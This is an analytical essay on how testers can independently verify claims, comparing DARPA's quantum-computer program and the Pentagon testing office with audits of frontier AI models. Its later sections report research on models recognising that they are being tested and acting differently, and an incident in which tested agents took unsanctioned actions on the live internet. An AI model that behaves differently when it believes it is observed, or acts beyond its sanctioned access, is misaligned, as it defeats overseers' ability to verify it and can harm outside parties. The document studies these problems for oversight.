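Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, which slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. In November 2025, he defended the wider overhaul of weapons buying by saying he meant to accept more risk in acquisition to reduce risk in operations. Delay also puts soldiers at risk, because a soldier who waits 12 years for a well-tested weapon is in danger during those years.

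He has a point about duplication, since the Pentagon office checks the work of the services' own test organizations. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. It identified a higher risk of faulty weapons reaching troops because of the cuts, but no case in which this had happened.

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging," saying that such a small staff could not oversee the most important programs. The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 complained that he had not produced the analysis behind either the cuts or the promised savings. The office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganization had affected its testing.

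The dispute cannot be settled on cost alone. Auditors once expected rework on the F-35 to cost about $170 million a year. To justify $300 million a year through savings, the functions Hegseth cut would have to prevent nearly two problems of that size at any given time. That is possible in a department with more than 100 large programs, but nobody has shown it. This comparison also leaves out the lives of troops who receive a weapon that fails, and preventing such failures is the main reason the office exists.

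The critics have a stronger case about how easily the Secretary cut the office. Congress had given it a legal mandate, a Senate-confirmed director and a direct reporting line to Congress, but the Secretary whose weapons it tests still controlled its staff. He removed three-quarters of its civilian posts with a memo. Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Lawmakers say he has not complied.

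### Who can test frontier AI models

DARPA could assemble hundreds of quantum experts because government laboratories had employed quantum physicists for decades. Frontier AI has no comparable pool of independent experts. Most people who have trained the largest models did so at a handful of companies, and outsiders rarely have enough computing power to learn the same skills.

The government has some of the knowledge testers need. A scientist at a nuclear weapons laboratory can tell whether a model's answer about a bomb is correct without knowing how to train a model. Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with tools, prompting or further training, is a different skill. If the testers do this badly, the scientist will see only the model's weaker answers and may conclude that the model is harmless.

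People with that skill often come from the companies. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving went to the UK AI Security Institute from Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano led a research team at OpenAI before he became head of safety at the US government's testing institute. Miles Brundage, lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, used to advise OpenAI on policy. There seems to be no public count of how often people move between companies and testers.

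Banning people who have worked at AI companies would be a mistake, since they know where a company is likely to have cut corners. DARPA's rules suggest a narrower approach. Testers could be required to sell any shares in AI companies, including rivals of the company under test, and to avoid testing a former employer's models for a year or two. It is harder to keep testers from being influenced by the prospect of a job at a company they test, which can pay far more than a government or a charity. A fixed waiting period before they may join such a company would protect the results, but it would also make testing a less attractive career.

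### When the company pays its own auditor

Taxpayers fund the British and American institutes. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 without payment. Other testers are businesses that sell their services to AI companies. If outside audits become routine, AI companies will probably pay for most of them, as companies do for financial audits.

An auditor paid by the company it audits may lose the contract if it writes a harsh report. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from an AI company and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report has a 50% chance of ending the relationship, writing it costs the auditor an average of 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million. This matters even if no auditor is corrupt, because many findings are open to interpretation and companies can gradually switch to auditors who interpret them favorably.

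The best evidence on how to keep testers independent comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported far fewer dirty plants as clean, and the plants cut their pollution.

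The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. It is also easy to measure a chimney's smoke a second time, but nobody can easily recheck an auditor's judgment that a model is unlikely to deceive its users, so a pool might do less good in AI than it did in Gujarat.

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale that ranks audits by how little they rely on trusting the company. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The scale does not change who pays, but it makes a weak audit easier to recognize. A company that bought a level 1 audit could not present it as equal to a rival's level 3. An auditor who has seen the company's internal records also can't as easily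 give it the benefit of the doubt.

A levy would keep companies from paying their auditors directly. Every frontier company could pay into a fund according to its size, and a public body could use the fund to assign auditors at a fixed fee. Companies could object to an auditor over a conflict of interest, as they can in QBI, but they could not pick one. The right to object needs a limit while there are few qualified auditors, because a company that can reject three out of four is effectively choosing its own auditor.

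Refusing payment does not make a tester fully independent. METR needs access to models before release, and if testing is voluntary, a company can decline to invite it next time. A tester that depends on such invitations has a reason to soften its criticism. DARPA's testers do not have this problem, because a company that refuses them access gives up its contract.

### Is a government tester safer from pressure?

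The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does not need fees from AI companies, and the safety problems it has found suggest that it has had the skill to detect bad news and enough freedom to report it, at least to the developers. But in 2026 it still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, which exposes it to the same risk that METR faces.

CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, also answers to politicians. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a new mission without a vote in Congress. The new mission was to test models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to defend American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. These two duties can conflict, because foreign regulators could use a finding that an American model is dangerous as an argument for restricting it.

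CAISI's independence would also be at risk if the Commerce Department took a stake in an AI company, as it plans to do with quantum companies. CAISI would then be testing the product of a company that its own department partly owned.

Political pressure can also work against a company. After the government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, officials had a public position to defend. A government tester who found the safeguards adequate would have embarrassed them, just as a private auditor who finds a flaw embarrasses a client. Customers would have had reason to doubt both a government verdict against Anthropic and a favorable one from an auditor Anthropic had paid.

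CAISI's record therefore gives no strong reason to think that a government tester is safer. The Pentagon testing office had far stronger legal protection than CAISI and still lost most of its posts within weeks. A government tester is largely free of commercial pressure, but a single minister can weaken it quickly.

Using both government and private testers would help if they face different pressures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government tester gives in to political pressure over a particular model and a 30% chance that a private one gives in to commercial pressure. If these events are independent, the chance that both testers give in is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The benefit shrinks if both need the company's permission to see the model. It also shrinks if the government wants the same answer as the company, as it may well do if it has invested in the company or wants the company's models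 to beat China's.

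## What testers may see and what they may publish

Even a tester with no conflicts of interest is of little use if the company can hide the evidence or block the report. DARPA's quantum testers see a great deal and report to the rest of the government, but the public learns little from them beyond which companies remain in the program.

### Into the test team

Before Stage C, DARPA sees a company's design, its research plan, and any results from its own component tests that help the evaluation. QBI is an unclassified program, so the secrets are mostly commercial, such as the recipe for a chip's materials. DARPA works out with each company how the testers will handle this information and advises the company on protecting it from others.

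The testers may work inside a company, but DARPA does not require it. When it announced the Stage A companies, DARPA said it can also use federal and state test facilities. In September 2026, Microsoft opened a research center in Maryland, where it provides qubits built on its newest chip, Majorana 2, for DARPA to test.

Testing on the company's premises protects the chip and saves the government from duplicating the equipment that runs it. But if Microsoft's engineers pick the best chip and tune it before the testers arrive, the testers learn only how well that chip works under the company's settings. They would learn more by drawing a chip at random from a batch and choosing some of the settings themselves.

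### Out of the test team

DARPA shares its results with the wider US government, according to Defense News' *DARPA continues quest to validate quantum computing utility* (2025), but releases much less to the public. Testers may disclose a company's proprietary information only if both the company and DARPA give explicit permission. DARPA usually also restricts publication of data that it generated itself and that contains no company secrets, but it decides case by case.

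Companies have more freedom than testers, because DARPA told applicants that it did not expect to restrict what they release about their own data. A company can therefore announce its own good measurements right away, while a tester who gets a bad one may need the company's consent to publish it. Suppose a company's qubits meet their specification in seven of ten government tests, and the company consents to publishing only those seven. The government would know that three tests failed, but the public would see a perfect record. Readers could allow for the missing results if they knew there were ten tests, but DARPA's published rules do not require anyone to tell them.

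The program's announcements have the same bias. DARPA names the companies it accepts or promotes once they have signed contracts, but not the applicants it rejects.

Without this secrecy, a startup might not apply, because investors could abandon it over a rejection that DARPA might later reverse, as it did with Atom Computing. Companies would also show the testers less if rivals could read the results. The secrecy does little harm while only the government relies on the verdict, but it causes trouble when a company cites the verdict in a public argument, as Microsoft did in 2026.

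### What Microsoft claims to have built

Most qubits store information in one place, where a small disturbance can corrupt it. Microsoft wants to build a "topological" qubit, which spreads the information over the two ends of a very thin wire. The wire joins a semiconductor to a superconductor, and physicists predict that in the right magnetic field a state called a Majorana zero mode will appear at each end. Together the two modes record the wire's parity, which is whether it holds an even or odd number of electrons. A disturbance at one end should be unable to change the parity.

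This protection depends on an energy gap, the minimum energy needed to create a stray particle-like excitation in the wire. Without a gap, stray excitations appear easily and scramble the parity.

A working topological qubit would be very valuable. Ivezic, in *DARPA’s Most Rigorous Quantum Evaluation Is Led by Its Least Proven Contenders*, gives its promised error rate as about one in a million operations, compared with about one in a thousand for conventional qubits. A common rule of thumb puts the error rate of a logical qubit at

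0.1 × (100*p*)^((*d* + 1)/2),

where *p* is the physical error rate and *d* is the distance of the error-correcting code. To get down to one error in 10¹⁵, conventional qubits need a distance of 27, and topological ones need only 7. With the formula that Gidney used for the number of physical qubits, 2(*d* + 1)², that is 1,568 physical qubits for each logical one in the first case and 128 in the second. Microsoft's machine would use different codes, so this is only a rough guide to the saving.

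Physicists had reason to be wary of the claim. A team affiliated with Microsoft had reported evidence of Majorana zero modes in *Nature* in 2018, but the paper was retracted in 2021 because of problems in how the team had analyzed and presented its data. Other physicists had begun to question the results once they could examine the data, according to InternetUA's *DARPA перевірить квантову технологію Microsoft* (2026).

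In February 2025, Microsoft published a paper in *Nature* and announced a chip, Majorana 1. Microsoft (2025) called the chip the first quantum processor with a "Topological Core" and said the design could scale to a million qubits. The company added that it was building a prototype in the final phase of DARPA's program.

The paper reported something narrower. Microsoft's researchers connected a wire into a loop and measured its capacitance, which should depend on the wire's parity. The reading jumped between two values, and the size of the jump rose and fell in a regular pattern as they changed the magnetic field through the loop. They interpreted the jumps as changes in parity.

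This is called a Z measurement. Showing that a device is a qubit also requires a second kind, the X measurement, because an ordinary switch that flips at random would also give two values in a Z measurement. Chetan Nayak, who leads the hardware work, presented X data in a talk the following month, but many physicists remained unconvinced (Science News, *Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft’s new topological quantum chip*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that if the claim holds up, topological qubits have reached roughly the point that conventional ones had reached 20 to 30 years earlier (*FAQ on Microsoft’s topological qubit thing*).

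### Legg's critique

On June 24, 2026, *Nature* published a critique by Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, together with a reply from Microsoft. Legg examined how Microsoft had decided where to look for the jumping signal, but did not directly analyze the signal itself.

A wire has the right properties only at certain combinations of magnetic field and voltage. Microsoft searched for these with its "topological gap protocol", a statistical test that uses measurements of how easily current flows through the device. The team then measured the capacitance at a setting that had passed. Legg, in *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport*, makes four main objections:

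- The test gives inconsistent answers. Microsoft could run it with different settings of the junctions at the ends of the wire. In one device, the setting that Microsoft reported showed a gap, but another setting showed no gap in the same region.
- The code had errors. One part highlighted only the largest region that passed. Another part assumed that the voltages were symmetric around zero, when in one device they ran from −66.18 to +63.64 microvolts. When Legg corrected both, further regions passed in another device, and the one Microsoft had studied there turned out to be a small, secondary region.
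- Microsoft missed a chance to check its theory. A reviewer had asked whether there were other regions where the experiment had not worked. The team answered that it had investigated the only region that passed within the range it explored. Legg considers this inaccurate, and points out that the signal should also have appeared in the other regions if Microsoft was right.
- The underlying current measurements, which the paper did not show, look to him like those of a disordered wire with no clear gap. Electrons trapped in accidental pockets called quantum dots can also produce a jumping signal.

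### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft answered that Legg had criticized the wrong part of the experiment. The team used the gap test only to choose where to measure, and based its conclusions on the capacitance signal. Microsoft saw two stable values in that signal, and they followed the predicted pattern. In a wire without a gap, many stray states would contribute to the signal and blur the two values together, so Microsoft considers the signal itself to be evidence of a gap.

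The team had also tried to make the signal disappear, and it did when they changed the wire's voltage, lowered the magnetic field, cut the loop or injected stray excitations. They repeated the experiment on the same device and on a second one. They complained that Legg had not addressed these checks or offered another model that could reproduce the whole pattern.

Microsoft admitted to a "minor off-by-one-pixel bug". According to the company, correcting it changed the estimated gap by less than 5 millionths of an electronvolt at more than 96% of the points and added one new region in the device Legg had singled out. The region Microsoft had studied still passed. Microsoft said its answer to the reviewer was correct because the other regions lay outside the range where it had measured parity. It had already argued in *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)* (2025) that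 the experiment was never meant to be an exhaustive survey.

The checks are Microsoft's best evidence, since random noise would be unlikely to vanish each time the theory predicts. But they do not rule out every ordinary explanation, and Legg's third objection is still a good one. Measuring parity in the new regions would test the theory in places Microsoft had not chosen beforehand. Legg also notes that Microsoft now uses the capacitance measurement to establish the gap, although the original paper used the gap test to establish the conditions for that measurement.

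Both sides were less careful in their publicity than in their papers. Legg concluded that physicists should consider other explanations, but his university announced evidence that the breakthrough "was built on flawed foundations" (University of St Andrews' *Critique published by Nature challenges Microsoft’s quantum computing claims* (2026)). Microsoft relied on a disputed measurement to advertise a processor.

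Microsoft deserves credit for putting its data online, which allowed Legg to find the coding errors. Even so, *Nature* took 13 months to accept his critique after receiving it in March 2025. By the time it appeared, Microsoft had announced Majorana 2, which uses lead instead of aluminum as the superconductor. The company reports that the new chip's parity now lasts between 20 seconds and a minute, and it has moved up its target for a practical machine to 2029, as *Scientific American* reported. Ivezic points out that the paper on the new chip again shows only the Z measurement.

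### The appeal to DARPA

When the critique came out, Nayak told reporters that Microsoft stood by its results. He added that DARPA had moved the company to the final phase after "independently evaluating our results—those in the public realm and proprietary" (Scientific American's *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft’s ‘topological qubit’ doesn’t hold up*).

Nayak had grounds for citing DARPA, whose experts had studied Microsoft's work for two years and had seen evidence that Legg had not. DARPA had also dropped two of the four companies in the pilot, so reaching the final phase was not automatic. Microsoft also has a legitimate reason not to publish everything, since its rivals would read it. By September it was providing its new chips for DARPA to test, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed its qubits were only noise.

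But DARPA made its decision in February 2025, before there were any results on Majorana 2. When DARPA announced it, Altepeter listed government testing of components and hardware among the things his team was now ready for. Microsoft's *The Majorana 2 quantum processor* describes the earlier review as covering the company's architectural designs and its engineering plan for a prototype. An engineer can judge that such a plan is sound if the qubits work, without determining whether they do.

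Ivezic suggests several reasons why DARPA might have moved Microsoft to the next stage. DARPA's experts may have seen convincing secret results. They may also have thought the idea worth testing even if it would probably fail, because missing a real breakthrough would be far worse than running another round of tests. Outsiders cannot tell which reasons mattered.

A calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an outsider gives Microsoft's physics a 30% chance of being right. Reviewers who are looking for ideas worth testing might promote the company 90% of the time if the physics is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. After the promotion, the chance that the physics is right is

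(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%.

Suppose the company also passes a hardware test that a real topological qubit would pass 90% of the time and a false one only 5% of the time. The chance that the qubit is real then rises to about 92%. With these invented numbers, entering Stage C is weak evidence for the physics, but passing its tests would be strong evidence. In late November 2026, InternetUA still described DARPA's check of the technology as upcoming.

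Others have also treated the stages as endorsements. Perez's article was titled *DARPA, Microsoft Hail Quantum Chip Breakthrough*, but Altepeter, whom it quoted, had said only that his team was ready to evaluate Microsoft's designs and hardware. PsiQuantum called its own entry into the final phase a "significant milestone". The Foundation for American Innovation's *DARPA’s QBI Cuts Through the Quantum Hype* (2025) praised the program for giving the field a rubric that can "call balls and strikes", although DARPA mostly announces which companies remain in the program rather than every result.

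DARPA could prevent much of this confusion without revealing any secrets. Each time it promotes a company to the next stage, it could publish a sentence on what its team has measured, what it has only read about and what it has not yet examined. When it promoted Microsoft in February 2025, for example, it could have said whether any government scientist had measured a topological qubit.

### A tester that publishes failures

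Unlike DARPA's testers, the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) has a duty to report publicly. It summarizes its findings on major weapons each year. If a report contains restricted information, the law requires the director to give Congress an unrestricted version at the same time. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has more than 340 pages, with separate entries for weapons such as the F-35 and the Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic missile.

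These entries can report a system's failings bluntly. The office's report for fiscal year 2020 assessed the electromagnetic catapults that launch aircraft from the carrier *Gerald R. Ford*. The Navy required them to average 4,166 launches between serious failures, but they averaged 181. Readers who had heard that the new catapults would be more reliable than the old steam ones could see how far they fell short of the requirement.

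The catapult's maker also has trade secrets, and the Navy's enemies would like to know its weaknesses. The office could still publish the requirement and the result, because nobody can learn from either number how to build a catapult or attack one. DARPA could publish a similar pair of numbers for a qubit, but it would need the company's agreement, because the quantum companies keep their technology, whereas the Navy is buying the catapults.

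A legal duty to write reports does not guarantee that people can find them. As of July 31, 2026, all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to the lawmakers' letter published by Senator Warren's office. The lawmakers asked Hegseth what analysis had led to the removal and urged him to restore the reports immediately. They argued that Congress had always meant the public to have the reports, but the passage of law they quote only requires the director to give the unclassified version to Congress. A law for AI testing could avoid this by requiring the tester to publish its findings and a separate archive to keep copies.

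### Four levels of access to an AI company

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would tell readers how much access lies behind an audit's conclusion.

| Level | Usual length | What the auditor sees | What the reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an online interface, including its written reasoning, with some safety filters switched off; selected documents and staff | The company's statements about its training and practices, and that it has no hidden systems |
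| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training data and logs; records of computing use and past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and that the company is not deliberately deceiving anyone |
| 3, high | Several years | Every model in full, all training data, and any system, decision or relevant message the auditor asks for | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
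| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several separate teams | That nobody has invented a way to cheat that the designers of the checks did not foresee |

Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help a beginner break into a bank's computers. A level 1 auditor could spend three weeks trying to get such help from the model. A level 2 auditor could also repeat some of the company's tests and read its records to see whether managers had ignored a bad result. At level 3, the auditor could check whether the company was using a more dangerous version internally. Level 4 is for cases where the company might be forging its records, as a country might under an arms control treaty.

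The authors estimate that level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 costs $1 million or more, and the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year with heavy investment.

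### Why the top levels are out of reach

Funding alone is not yet enough to reach the two highest levels, which require auditors to establish that they have seen everything that matters. Even small omissions can be serious. For example, an employee could carry a model out of a data center on a USB stick, or switch off a safeguard with a simple change.

One partial solution is to account for all of a company's computing power. If auditors can account for 97% of the computing a company did last year, a secret training run can have used at most 3%. That rules out a hidden model that would have needed 10%, but not one that would have needed 2%. This method only works if auditors can trust the records, and the techniques for proving what a computer was used for are not ready for the largest models.

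Auditors also need to see information that would be disastrous to leak. Brundage and colleagues compare this with arms control, where inspectors need to count a country's warheads without learning how to build them. A cryptographic method called a "zero-knowledge proof" could let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but it still takes too much computing to be practical for frontier models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that keeps both the model and the test questions secret, but only on small models that no customer uses.

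Auditors can learn little from a full inspection about changes the company makes afterward. They could work permanently inside the company, as American regulators do at the largest banks and at nuclear plants. They could also install equipment that signals when the system changes, but engineers have not yet shown that such equipment works at a leading AI company and that nobody can fool it.

DARPA has an easier job in this respect. Its testers only need to know whether the machine a company shows them works, and that doesn't depend on any other machine the company has not shown them. An AI auditor who finds one model safe has learned nothing about a model the company withholds, which may be the one that causes harm.

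### Who writes up an outside test

Most of what the public knows about outside tests of AI models comes from the companies' own launch documents and system cards, the long reports they publish with a new model. Companies do sometimes report bad news. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it mentioned that 1,000 hours of outside attacks had not produced a universal jailbreak, but also that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

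A summary of testing is hard to interpret without knowing what access the testers had. A thousand hours of attacks mean less if the attackers could not tell which filter had blocked them, or if they had to stop whenever the company suspended an account. Readers also need to know whether the testers could have published a result the company disliked.

METR gave an unusually clear account of such terms when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before the model's release in 2025. Its testers could read some of the model's reasoning as well as its answers, and OpenAI gave them background information that they could not verify. METR disclosed that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Readers who know about the approval can take it into account, even if OpenAI changed nothing important.

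Many readers of test results never learn what terms the testers agreed to. Brundage and colleagues found that AI companies and outside testers usually negotiate individual contracts with strict confidentiality, and that companies sometimes do not reveal who the testers were. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing. AEF-1, a proposed standard, would have testers disclose who they are, what they examined, what access they lacked and what limits the company placed on publication.

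### A minimum public verdict

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give their full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. The company could publish this summary itself, with the auditor's statement that it is fair.

An even shorter verdict would prevent the confusion over Microsoft. It needs only five entries, shown here for a possible test of Majorana 2 and for a fictional AI model.

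| Entry | Quantum chip | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The qubit keeps its parity for at least 20 seconds and allows both Z and X measurements | No method gets past the cyberattack safeguards on most harmful requests |
| Version tested | Three Majorana 2 chips that the testers drew at random | Model 4.1 with the filters in use on March 3 |
| Access | Two months in the company's laboratory; testers chose the settings | Four weeks online; testers could switch off each filter but could not see the model's internal workings |
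| Result | Passed, failed or inconclusive, with the measured times | Failed: testers found one method, which the company has received |
| Expiry | When the company changes the chip's design | After six months, or sooner if the model or filters change |

Neither column reveals how to build the chip or how to get past the safeguards. The fourth entry of the AI verdict discloses that a method exists, which may encourage attackers to look for it. The tester could therefore wait a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, before publishing, so that the company can repair the flaw. If the company is already selling the model, a longer delay would leave its customers relying on a safeguard that does not work.

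The company should be able to correct factual errors and remove real secrets, but not to change the result or postpone its publication indefinitely. The tester and the company have to agree on the claim to be tested and the publication date before testing begins. Otherwise, the company could wait for the result and then decide that it was confidential. The tester should also publish an entry when a test starts, with the result marked "not yet known", so that there is a public record of the test even if the company would rather there weren't.

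A five-line verdict would tell a customer or a reporter whether anyone had tested a disputed claim. In June 2026, when Nayak cited DARPA's evaluation, a public entry for the topological qubit could have shown whether the government had measured one or only reviewed the plans for a machine that would use them. A verdict that short cannot settle a scientific dispute, however. Legg, for example, needed Microsoft's raw data to find the errors in its code.

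## Why safety claims are harder to verify than performance claims

If a quantum computer finds the prime factors of a 2,048-bit number, anyone can multiply them to confirm the result. Critics could still object to the machine's price or speed, but they could no longer argue that it is impossible. A safety claim has no equivalent demonstration. A company that promises its model will not help anyone break into a bank's computers is predicting how the model will answer every request it receives, including those from people trying hard to get that help. Even a thousand harmless answers would not prove the promise true, because a single later failure would disprove it.

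### How many clean trials are enough

Testers can make such a promise more modest by stating it as a rate, for example that the model fails in fewer than one use in 1,000. Let *p* be the failure rate they want to rule out. If the trials are independent, a model that fails at that rate has a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting through *n* trials without a failure. For 95% confidence, testers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

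(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

Weapons testers use the same formula for devices that can be used only once. ReliaSoft, a maker of reliability software, describes its use for missiles, which either succeed or fail. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning* gives the example of a fuse that must ignite more than 90% of the time. Testers could show this with 95% confidence by testing 29 fuses without a failure.

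A test this strict rejects many good products. A fuse that ignites 95% of the time is better than required, but it would pass all 29 trials only 23% of the time. DOT&E calls the chance of rejecting a good system "producer risk" and the chance of accepting a bad one "consumer risk". Testers can lower the producer risk by allowing a few failures, but then they have to test for longer. In one of DOT&E's examples, a test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles and has a producer risk of 58%. Allowing five failures lowers that risk to 32% but takes 18,550 miles.

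An army can tolerate one dud fuse in ten. But an AI model that gets 10 million requests a day and fails once in a million would fail ten times a day, which may be too often for the worst kinds of harm. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million trials. These would cost $30,000 if each trial is a single question costing one cent, but $30 million if each is a long task for an AI agent costing $10, and somebody would still have to judge the results.

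### Attackers do not choose their questions at random

The formula assumes the trials resemble real use. A British defense manual, SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration*, requires test items to represent the production version, keep the same build throughout the test and be used much as they would be in service. AI companies change their models often, so even a fixed build is hard to guarantee. The larger problem is that nobody knows what typical use looks like when some users are attackers.

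Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one in 1,000 differently worded requests. An attacker who tries 1,000 wordings at random has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal. Once one of them finds a wording that works, others can copy it, and the model may then fail almost every time. Operational testers of weapons also account for enemies, for example by jamming radars, but an enemy can't try thousands of countermeasures against a missile from home in an afternoon.

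Weapons testers can also predict results between the points they have tested. If a missile hits targets at 10 and 20 kilometers, physics gives them good reason to expect a hit at 15. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* explains that this fails for machine learning because small changes in the input often cause chaotic changes in behavior, and testers have no underlying theory for making such predictions. A model that refuses a request in English may answer it when it is written in Welsh or placed in a spreadsheet.

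Trials can also be less informative than they look. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to do some of the work. A refusal should not count as a clean trial, because it does not show what the model would have done had it agreed.

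### When a weak test helps the company

DARPA's testers look for exaggeration because a quantum company may gain investors and contracts by overstating what its machine can do. An AI company may instead gain by understating a dangerous ability. If testers find that its model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, the company may have to delay the launch, pay for more safeguards or accept government controls like those on Fable 5.

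A poor test hurts a company that claims performance but helps one that claims safety. If DARPA's testers run a chip badly, its maker gets a low score and has good reason to complain and show them how to do better. If the people testing an AI company's model are short of time or skill, they find less danger, and the company has no commercial reason to correct them. Someone testing for a dangerous ability should therefore begin by assuming that the model has it, whereas DARPA can safely begin by assuming that a machine will not work.

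Companies do not always want their technology to look harmless. Anthropic advertised Mythos 5's cybersecurity skills to the specialists who could buy it, and a company may exaggerate a danger to make its technology seem more advanced. A company may also suffer if it overlooks a real danger and something goes wrong, but it gets the sales immediately, while the disaster may never happen or may harm somebody else.

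Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and to keep companies from gaming the audit criteria. A company that knew the test questions could train its model to refuse those and little else. This would be harder to detect than a quantum company tuning its machine for a known benchmark, because the machine would still have to solve the benchmark problem.

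### Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation determines how much of a model's ability the testers see. UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to attack simulated networks. The model was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens. It also failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial system. Because it got stuck on the ordinary computers along the way, the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

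Even the wording of a question can change the result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well on one model, GPT-4.1, and used them on every other model. Li's team assembled 20 questions. For each model, the team tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions on a fifth of the records and kept the best combination.

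The score was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The fixed questions understated the models' ability by up to 0.08, more than half the 0.13 gap between the best and worst of the study's 12 models. Choosing questions specially made almost no difference for GPT-5.4, but the researchers could not have known that in advance.

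A low score on a test for a dangerous ability gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers could check their own skill by having colleagues train models to hide an ability and then trying to recover it. If a team succeeds with only two of ten such models, its report that a new model is harmless should not reassure anyone.

### Models that recognize a test

The ability that Li and colleagues measured is a problem for testers because a language model may behave differently if it recognizes a test from the instructions and files it reads. By contrast, a qubit has the same error rate whether or not a government scientist is present. Similarly to a model that recognizes a test, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but evaluation awareness can emerge from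 training without anyone intending it.

Li and colleagues asked 12 models whether records came from tests or real use, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest in its family. Some of this performance may come from recognizing a writing style. About 11% of the variation in the models' ratings of real conversations depended on which AI model had written the replies, and the researchers had to correct for it. Because the researchers asked the question directly, the experiment does not show how often models would make this distinction unprompted.

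Models may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six models that anyone can download. In each model, they found a signal that separated test questions from ordinary chats, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no hint that it had noticed a test, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which answers would give one. Part of the signal may reflect the subject matter, since a school math problem doesn't look much like an ordinary chat. But testers who only read what a model writes could often miss that it has recognized a test. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that about 29% of the records from its main set of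 behavioral tests showed signs that Mythos Preview had privately considered whether it was being tested.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found little effect when models' output mentioned being tested. Both findings could be right if the effect depends on the model and the task, in which case a tester can't assume it is small for a new model. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output mentioned being tested so often.

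### The UK institute's July test

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing AI agents on two cybersecurity challenges that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To see what the agents could do, it had left them connected to the internet and switched off some safety filters. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In 122 attempts, AISI found 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to a passage of its technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

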